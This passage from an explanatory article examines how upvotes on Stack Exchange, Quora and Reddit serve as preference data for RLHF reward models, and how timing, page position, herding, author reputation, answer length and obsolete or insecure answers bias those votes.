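| 4. Relevant evidence | A ChatGPT answer that uses relevant passages | One that uses irrelevant passages |
| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

For the relevance axiom, the irrelevant answers came from the ten questions most similar to the original, excluding rewordings of it. These questions supplied about 40 answers on average, and popular answers were picked more often than unpopular ones. A popular answer to a different question is usually well written and of a sensible length, so the model has to use the question to identify the answer as irrelevant.

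The paid raters also checked each kind of pair, and kinds in which they chose the intended answer less than 70 per cent of the time were dropped. This excluded the basic comparison in the groundedness axiom. Raters preferred the answer with search results only 57 per cent of the time, since ChatGPT often knew enough to answer without searching. Other kinds passed, including comparisons of ChatGPT's search-based answers with the worst human answers.

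Rosset and colleagues then trained the same small model on progressively more axioms, for the same number of steps each time, and compared the results with StackLLaMA's preference model, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Preference model | Finding the top-voted answer | Agreement with raters on research questions, % | Agreement with raters on WebGPT answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 31.2 | 38.3 | 51.1 |
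| Votes and axiom 1 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| Votes and axioms 1–2 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| Votes and axioms 1–4 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 58.6 |
| Votes and axioms 1–5 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 58.1 |
| StackLLaMA's preference model | 26.8 | not tested | 56.1 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 15.0 | not tested | 56.7 |

The first column of results comes from a ranking test on Stack Exchange. Each model ranked a question's real answers together with about 40 answers to related questions. It scored 100 points for ranking the top-voted answer first, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on, and the column shows the average. StackLLaMA's model did poorly even though it had trained on votes from the same network, because almost all the competing answers were off-topic and its training pairs had never included off-topic answers. The relevance axiom, which trains a model to rank on-topic answers above off-topic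 ones, more than doubled the small model's score.

The WebGPT test is a fairer comparison between the two projects, since neither had trained on its data. It contains 17,622 pairs of machine-written answers on which paid raters had a clear preference. The vote-only model was barely better than guessing. StackLLaMA's model agreed with the raters 56.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. With all five axioms, the small model agreed 58.1 per cent of the time and a 7-billion-parameter version 59.9 per cent. The axioms' advantage over StackLLaMA is much smaller here than in the ranking test.

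Rosset and colleagues wrote 500 difficult research questions, such as how the Aztecs' location helped them conquer an empire, and collected answers from several language models. At least three raters compared each pair of answers. The vote-only model agreed with the majority of raters 38.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Raters preferred GPT-4 to ChatGPT in 94 per cent of pairs, but the vote-only model agreed with them on only 28 per cent of those pairs. On average, it ranked answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, highest.

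The relevance axiom slightly reduced agreement with the raters. The big improvement came with the groundedness axiom, which introduced the first machine-written answers. With all the axioms, the model reached 66.8 per cent agreement, just above GPT-4's 65.4 per cent, though GPT-4 lost some agreement by judging some pairs to be ties. The raters' kappa was only 0.42, which corresponds to two raters agreeing on about 71 per cent of pairs, so neither model was far below the level of a single rater.

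Most of the failure probably lies in how a small, older model extends voters' preferences to unfamiliar text, so these results don't show that voters like the opposite of what raters like. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on similar Stack Exchange votes also used no purpose-made comparisons, yet the one with 7 billion parameters agreed with chatbot users' choices 62.8 per cent of the time. That model was about 30 times larger than the small one and started from a much newer language model. These results give developers a reason to test a vote-trained preference model on machine-written answers before using it in RLHF.

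### When a strong preference model disagrees with voters

Wang and colleagues assumed that many votes were wrong and tried to remove them. They used an existing preference model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, to score both answers in each pair, and dropped the pair if the answer with fewer votes scored higher. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs.

Filtering raised average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 62.8 to 72.2 per cent for Quora, but only from 71.7 to 72.5 per cent for Stack Exchange. On RewardBench alone, accuracy for Quora rose from 69.0 to 85.4 per cent. A second experiment, with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, added another strong preference model, Athene-70B-RM, as a filter. Each filter raised the average by a little over one percentage point, and using both together did no better than using Qwen's alone. The filters themselves averaged 77 per cent, so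 filtering closed only a small part of the gap between them and the models trained on unfiltered votes.

Wang and colleagues then trained separate models on pairs that the Qwen filter had kept and pairs it had removed. The table shows some of the groups, sorted by how much higher the filter rated the voters' choice:

| Filter's rating of the voters' choice minus its rating of the other answer | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
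|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 (kept) | 62.8 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| 0 to 0.7 (kept) | 62.9 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| −1.6 to 0 (removed) | 38.1 | 36.0 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| −10 to −1.6 (removed) | 37.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 24.6 |

On RewardBench, the models trained on removed pairs were right only 15.8 to 20.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these models had learned to prefer the worse response. Reversing their choices would give 79.7 to 84.2 per cent accuracy, nearly as high as that of the models trained on the kept pairs.

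Wang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat such pairs as noise. They argue that the contradictions reflect genuine human preferences, and that a model should see all of them and learn what they have in common. They also warn that filtering teaches a model to copy the filter's criteria. Another reading is that these voters were wrong. If reversing the labels produces a good preference model, the votes on these pairs seem to favour the less helpful response.

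The experiment can't show which of these interpretations is right, because the way the filter selects pairs would produce much the same result even if the votes were random. Random votes would match the filter's choices on about half the pairs. Removing those pairs leaves a set in which every label is the opposite of the filter's choice. A model trained on that set would learn to contradict the filter, and would do badly on any benchmark where the filter does well.

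Wang and colleagues don't report what share of pairs the filter removed, and the small benefit of filtering Stack Exchange doesn't show that the share was small. Even if a third of the labels conflicted with the filter, the other two thirds would outnumber them, and a model trained on all the pairs could still do well on these benchmarks, as models trained on pairs decided by one or two votes did. The large improvement from filtering Quora suggests that its votes were much closer to an even split, or that they shared some strong bias that the filter removed.

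Both readings are probably right about some of the pairs. Suppose the votes pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time and the filter 85 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 32.5 per cent of pairs, and the votes would be right in about a third of those. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would raise the share of correct labels from 75 to 94 per cent, but it would also discard every pair where the votes were right and the filter was wrong.

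On a specialised programming question, those could be the most valuable pairs in the dataset. A developer could estimate how many there are by having experts compare a few hundred of the removed pairs without seeing the votes or ratings. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per judgement, and at that rate, having two experts judge each of 300 pairs would cost about $2,000.

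## What moves votes besides the quality of the answer

Xu and colleagues' experts provide a rough estimate that the answer with more upvotes is the worse one in about a third of pairs. Some of those errors are due to chance, but others have causes that researchers have measured, such as when an answer was posted, where it appeared on the page, who wrote it and how long it was.

### What cancels within a question

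Leaving downvotes aside, an answer's expected score is roughly

score = R × e × a

Here R is the number of people able to vote who open the page, e is the share of them who read this answer, and a is the share of those readers who upvote it. People who came before the answer existed count as not having read it, so e covers both time and position. For two answers to the same question,

score of A / score of B = (e_A × a_A) / (e_B × a_B)

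R cancels out, as does anything else that multiplies both scores equally, such as a popular subject, a high place in search results or a site where people vote generously. A developer wants to compare the two values of a, but differences in e distort the comparison, as does anything besides quality that makes readers more willing to upvote.

Dividing one answer's votes by another's cancels the effect of the question's popularity, but subtracting them does not, which is why Wang and colleagues' widest vote gaps came from busy pages. The effect also remains when a developer picks single answers for a model to imitate. For example, LIMA's minimum score of 10 favours answers to popular questions, regardless of how good the answers are.

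Whether a preference model learns a bias also depends on whether the bias is tied to something in the text. The model can learn a length bias directly from the answers. Their position on the page and their authors' names aren't in its input, so biases from those mostly add noise, unless early answers or famous authors' answers read differently from the rest.

### Time and position

Stack Overflow's users call the first answer's advantage the "fastest gun in the West" problem. *How Big Is the Fastest Gun in the West Bias?* (Ericson, 2014) measured it on questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score, by subtracting the second answer's score from the first's. The first answer led by an average of 0.43 votes when the second came one to five minutes later, and by 0.47 across gaps of any length, so a longer head start added little. The average lead was 0.35 on questions with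 up to 1,000 views and 4.1 on Stack Exchange's site for sceptics.

Half a vote can matter because a single vote decides many labels. Some of the lead may be deserved. Ericson points out that good programmers may type and read code faster. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2012 study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that early answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputation.

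A change in site design gives cleaner evidence about the effect of position. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest; after that, it listed them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes on pairs of tied answers before and after the change, using 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before and 2.8 million from after. It excluded pages with an accepted answer. Because the two answers had the same score, a difference in visible popularity couldn't explain a difference in votes.

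Voters were up to 30 per cent more likely to choose the older of two answers when it was listed first than when the two were listed in random order. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older of the two got about 45 per cent of the pair's votes when it came first and 35 per cent when the order was random. The random figure averages over both orders, so the older answer presumably got about 25 per cent when it came second.

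They also ran a controlled experiment in which paid workers chose the best of two or eight real answers to questions about English. The answers were listed in random order. Some workers saw no scores, while others saw invented scores that matched the order. When workers saw eight answers with invented scores, they chose one from the top half of the list 68 per cent of the time.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman compared the experiment with real votes on non-technical Stack Exchange sites. With two answers, the pattern was almost identical, even though the real sites had sorted their answers by genuine scores. With eight, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, so quality probably influenced their votes. Position doesn't fully explain the workers' choices either. With two answers and no scores, they slightly preferred the second, which the researchers couldn't explain.

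A hypothetical question shows how time and position combine. Someone asks how to add up only the visible rows of a spreadsheet after hiding some with a filter and others by hand. Answer A, posted immediately, gives a formula that skips the filtered rows but still counts those hidden by hand. Answer B, posted two hours later, gives a formula that skips both.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
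| Share of its readers who upvote it | 4% | 6% |
| Readers before B existed | 300 | 0 |
| Readers afterwards | 1,000 | 500 |
| Final score | 52 | 30 |

After B appears, it gets only half as many readers as A, because A already has 12 votes and is listed above it, and many people stop reading once they have a formula. The head start gives A 12 votes directly and many more through its higher position. This is an extreme case by Ericson's averages, but it could happen even if everyone who read both answers judged them correctly.

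Stanford's posting-time rule drops this pair because the answer with the higher score was posted first. This avoids a wrong label but does not supply the right one. B would need upvotes from more than 10.4 per cent of the people who read it, or 2.6 times A's rate, to overtake A among those 1,000 readers. The rule therefore keeps pairs in which readers upvote the later answer at a much higher rate, but drops those in which the rate is only moderately higher.

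It also assumes that the later answer had less exposure, which isn't always true. Stack Overflow pinned accepted answers to the top of the page until 2021, so a late answer that was accepted could have had the best position for years. When the company tested unpinning, it found no clear effect on upvotes for the other answers.

A developer could instead try to correct the scores. The public data record the day of each vote, so it is possible to count only votes from after both answers were up, which gives 40 for A and 30 for B. The next step is to divide out the value of the higher position, and the natural experiment allows a rough estimate of it. Suppose that the higher of two adjacent positions multiplies an answer's votes by w, and that without any position effect the older answer would get q votes for each vote the newer one gets. Then

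q × w = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

q / w = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33

Dividing the first line by the second gives w² = 2.45, so w is about 1.57. Dividing A's 40 later votes by w leaves about 25, so B wins with 30. The estimate comes from pages with 15 answers, where the effect is large, so a developer would need a different w for shorter pages. The data give only the day of each vote, so removing a two-hour head start means discarding all the first day's votes, which may be most of the votes on a quiet question.

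Position may matter more on crowded pages because people stop reading everything. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that the best predictors of a vote were an answer's place on the page and its share of the page's words. Both became more important as the number of answers grew. They suggest that readers cope with too many answers by relying on quick cues, though the people who vote on crowded pages might also be less careful to begin with.

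Askers relied on these two cues even more than voters did, so acceptance doesn't reliably correct for biased votes. Acceptance also attracts votes, especially on pages with many answers. A developer who adds a bonus for acceptance to the vote score therefore counts some of the asker's influence twice. Using only votes cast before acceptance would avoid this but discard all later votes.

### Herding

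Early votes may also change what later readers think of an answer. To test this, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news-sharing site. They did this to 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Randomisation matters because a good comment attracts both early and late votes, so the two would be correlated even if early votes did not influence later voters.

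An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 per cent. Artificial negative ratings had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The strength of this herding varied with the topic, so the figures may not apply to programming answers.

Two computer scientists later ran a similar test on Reddit, the source of SHP's votes. Every two minutes for five months, their program randomly upvoted the newest post, downvoted it or left it alone, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. They concluded that sites need defences against people who use votes to steer what others read.

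A 25 per cent lift is enough to create a preference between two equally good answers. Suppose both would have scored 20, but one gets a lucky early vote and ends at 25. Askell and colleagues' formula converts 25 to 5 and 20 to 4, so the lucky answer is preferred. Cho and colleagues' softer target does less harm, since it gives the lucky answer a probability of only 0.55. Requiring one score to be at least twice the other removes the pair, but also discards every real but modest difference in quality.

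Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) give the best estimates for Stack Exchange itself in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*. They couldn't randomise votes, so they used an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments were the time between the question and the answer, and the answer's place in the order of arrival. An early answer gets more early votes simply because it has been there longer.

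A first regression predicts each answer's early votes and position from its timing. A second regression then uses those predictions, instead of the actual early votes and position, to explain later votes. The quality of the answer affects the actual figures but, if the assumption holds, not the predictions. The table compares the resulting coefficients with those from ordinary regression. "Early" means the first 5 per cent of votes on a question's answers.

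| Site | Early votes: ordinary | Early votes: instrumental | Position: ordinary | Position: instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User (computing) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

About half of the herding effect estimated by ordinary regression seems to be due to quality, since good answers do well both early and late. The other half remains as an effect of the early votes. But ordinary regression underestimates the effect of position on two of the three sites.

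These figures need some caution because timing could affect later votes in other ways. For example, people who answer late have read the earlier answers and can improve on them. Dev and colleagues adjust for the author's reputation to allow for experts answering sooner, but admit that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise. The signs are also puzzling, because they number the top answer 1 in their worked example, which would make a positive coefficient favour answers lower down. They interpret it as an advantage for the top, so they presumably reversed the scale.

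Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman reached a different conclusion about visible scores. In their experiment, showing workers invented scores made them favour answers at the top of the page more, but the scores had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for position. Since the answer with the highest score was always at the top, the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of score from that of position. This disagreement about why herding happens makes little difference to a developer, because on Stack Exchange an early vote raises both an answer's score and its place on the page.

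The site could reduce herding by hiding scores until a reader has voted, or by shuffling the answers. Shuffling would make readers read more poor answers before finding a good one. Neither change would correct votes that people have already cast.

### The author's reputation

Stack Exchange shows each answer beside its author's reputation score and counts of gold, silver and bronze badges for achievements on the site. If readers trust authors with more reputation and badges, identical answers from different authors will get different vote scores.

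Dev and colleagues used another instrument to estimate how reputation affects votes: the popularity of the questions an author had answered in the past. Someone who happens to answer popular questions gains more reputation than an equally skilled person who doesn't. They found that the reputation score itself had only a small effect on votes, but badges had a considerable one. Gold badges, the rarest, had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze. Their effect was about twice as large on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because readers can check a proof more easily than a judgement about usage.

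The assumption behind this instrument is debatable, because people who choose popular questions may also be better at writing for a large audience, which would earn them votes on their next answer too. The small effect of the reputation score is better supported. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues also found that the score was a weak predictor of votes, although they didn't examine badges.

Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove the effect of author reputation, since the two answers usually have different authors. A preference model isn't given the badges, but it may learn to favor the habits of people who have them, such as a confident tone or a standard way of laying out code. A developer could limit this by pairing only answers whose authors have similar badges, which the public data make possible. But that would discard many pairs of expert and beginner answers, where the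 label is probably most often right.

### Length and formatting

The longer answer is the preferred one in 59.6 per cent of the Stack Exchange pairs that Singhal and colleagues used. The imbalance is mild and falls between the 55.7 per cent they found in WebGPT's paid comparisons and the 63.1 per cent in a dataset with machine-made labels. A longer answer may explain more, so the imbalance isn't necessarily a bias.

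In a regression by Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, an answer's share of the words on the page strongly predicted votes, but its number of words did not, and if anything had a slight negative effect. If voters wanted more information, the number of words should matter too, so they may instead be noticing whichever answer takes up the most room. This remains a guess, because the researchers couldn't measure quality separately. Links and readability, which might also indicate a careful answer, had little effect.

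Preference models amplified the mild imbalance in favor of longer answers. Singhal and colleagues had a language model write eight answers to the same question, then measured the correlation between an answer's length and the preference model's rating. It was 0.55 for the model trained on votes and 0.72 for the one trained on WebGPT's paid comparisons, even though length predicted the WebGPT labels less well than it predicted votes.

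Their explanation is that a preference model learns very little from most pairs. They tracked the difference between the model's ratings of the two answers in each training pair, and it usually stayed close to zero. The model became confident on only a few pairs, and in most of those the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. A few easy pairs can therefore influence the ratings more than their share of the data suggests.

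"A Long Way to Go" measured the effect of answer length in RLHF by grouping answers by length and comparing the reward model's ratings before and after training within each group. On Stack Exchange questions, 53 per cent of the improvement in ratings remained when answers of similar length were compared, and the rest came from writing longer answers. With WebGPT's data, only 2 per cent remained. Votes look much better than paid comparisons on this measure, but the language model's Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length, so it had less room to gain by adding words.

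The most direct correction is to balance the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and removed some from the more common side of each group until longer and shorter answers won equally often. If longer answers win more often in every group, a 59.6 per cent win rate means discarding about a fifth of the pairs.

Balancing made the preference model much less accurate at predicting votes, as the discussion of StackLLaMA mentioned, but it also brought the correlation with length down to −0.09. The balanced model still trained a better assistant. Its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated annotators preferred them 57 per cent of the time, even though such annotators tend to favour longer answers.

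In another correction, the researchers added pairs that ranked the worse answer to a question above a good answer to a different question. Accuracy rose from 70 to 72.6 per cent, and the correlation with length fell to 0.37. The annotators preferred the resulting assistant 58 per cent of the time, though its answers were as long as before. Like Rosset and colleagues' relevance axiom, these pairs train for relevance, which can't be judged from length.

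Changing the reinforcement learning worked less well. Tripling the penalty for drifting from the original language model shortened the Stack Exchange answers only from 257 to 250 tokens, and the annotators preferred them 45 per cent of the time. Adding an explicit penalty for length stopped training from improving the ratings. Balancing did not help on the dataset with machine-made labels, where it left the correlation with length almost unchanged and led to a worse assistant.

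Wang and colleagues evaluated WorldPM with style control, which adjusts for style when comparing finished models but leaves the training data unchanged. This method doesn't discard any training pairs, but if a preference model gives long answers higher scores, an assistant trained with it will still learn to favor them.

### Old answers and insecure code

An answer that was right in 2010 keeps the upvotes it earned then, even if the software has changed since. In a post about outdated answers, Stack Overflow acknowledged that a vote from the site's first day counts as much as one from today. Older posts also get too few downvotes to offset years of upvotes. As a result, newer answers stay low on the page, where few people see them.

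Developers often leave out old answers to avoid obsolete ones, as the developers of COIG-CQIA did with programming posts from before 2019. But a date filter can't catch a new answer that recommends an outdated method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 58.4 per cent of the obsolete answers they studied had probably been obsolete when posted. Developers can't rely on later edits either, since users had updated only 20.5 per cent of the obsolete answers. Answers about Node.js, Android and a few other technologies were especially likely to become obsolete.

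Stack Overflow (2022) responded by introducing a "Trending" sort, which gives recent votes more weight and uses the ordinary score when there are none. The company expected it to help most with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript and less with stable ones such as C. The default order didn't change, so most readers presumably still see the old ranking and are influenced by it when they vote.

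A developer can apply the same idea to training pairs, because the public data include the day of each vote. A simple version, which needn't match the site's own formula, is

weighted score = sum over all votes of 2^(−t / h)

where t is the age of a vote and h is the time it takes for a vote to lose half its weight. Suppose that an old answer has 200 votes that are 12 years old and a newer one has 40 votes that are 3 years old. If h is 3 years, the old votes count for 200 / 16, or 12.5, and the newer ones for 40 / 2, or 20. The label switches to the newer answer.

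Giving older votes less weight would discard good evidence without any benefit in mathematics, where a correct proof stays correct. It also conflicts with the remedy for herding that Dev and colleagues suggest, which is to give later votes less weight because later voters have seen more of other people's votes. A developer has to decide whether outdated votes or herding is the worse problem, and the answer probably differs between a JavaScript question and one about English grammar.

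Some popular answers were unsafe from the start. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) examined 953 groups of similar code examples from Stack Overflow and labelled 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had higher scores and about twice as many views (36,508 against 18,713). The paper concludes that readers can't rely on the community's feedback to tell secure code from insecure code.

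The difference in view counts makes it hard to say how much this harms preference pairs. If insecure answers tend to be on more popular questions, their higher scores may come partly from R, which cancels when both answers share a question. R doesn't cancel in instruction tuning, so a minimum score could admit insecure code more often than secure code. Even within a question, voters may miss a security flaw because insecure code usually runs fine. Checking examples with security tools or expert reviewers would help, but the votes would then add little to the tool's or reviewer's judgement.

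### Who votes and what they enjoy

Voters on Stack Exchange aren't representative of the people who use assistants. Dev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which women made up only 7 to 10 per cent of participants in Stack Overflow and two other software communities. Until recently, users also had to earn reputation before they could vote. That requirement may have made votes less dependent on page order and answer length, since Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues suspect that askers depend more on these cues because they know less than voters do. If so, the votes that Stack Overflow now gives newcomers without requiring reputation could make its voters more representative but also more easily swayed by position.

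Voters reward different things on different sites. On Programming Puzzles & Code Golf, people compete to write the shortest possible program, which is often almost unreadable. In the data that Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues studied, the site's questions averaged eight answers each, more than on any other site. A developer who neither limits the number of pairs nor excludes sites would collect many examples that teach a model to write bad code.

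General forums also reward entertainment, which is why LIMA's developers didn't trust Reddit's top comments as answers. Jokes and serious replies compete on the same page, so comparing replies within a page doesn't remove this preference. Reddit's voters also may not always consider what they are voting on. Dev and colleagues describe one study that found most Reddit users didn't read the articles they voted on, and another that found Reddit scores were poor predictors of independent opinions on 400 pairs of images, collected through a game. Both studies concern posts, though, and people who vote on replies to questions have at least read the text they are voting for.

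The usual correction is to choose forums whose voters seem to value help, as the Stanford researchers did for SHP. This excludes whole subjects, so a developer may end up with many votes about databases and few about family disputes or buying a used car. Reweighting the votes, for instance to give more influence to groups that rarely vote, would discard less data. But the public vote records are anonymous, so a developer can't tell who cast which vote.
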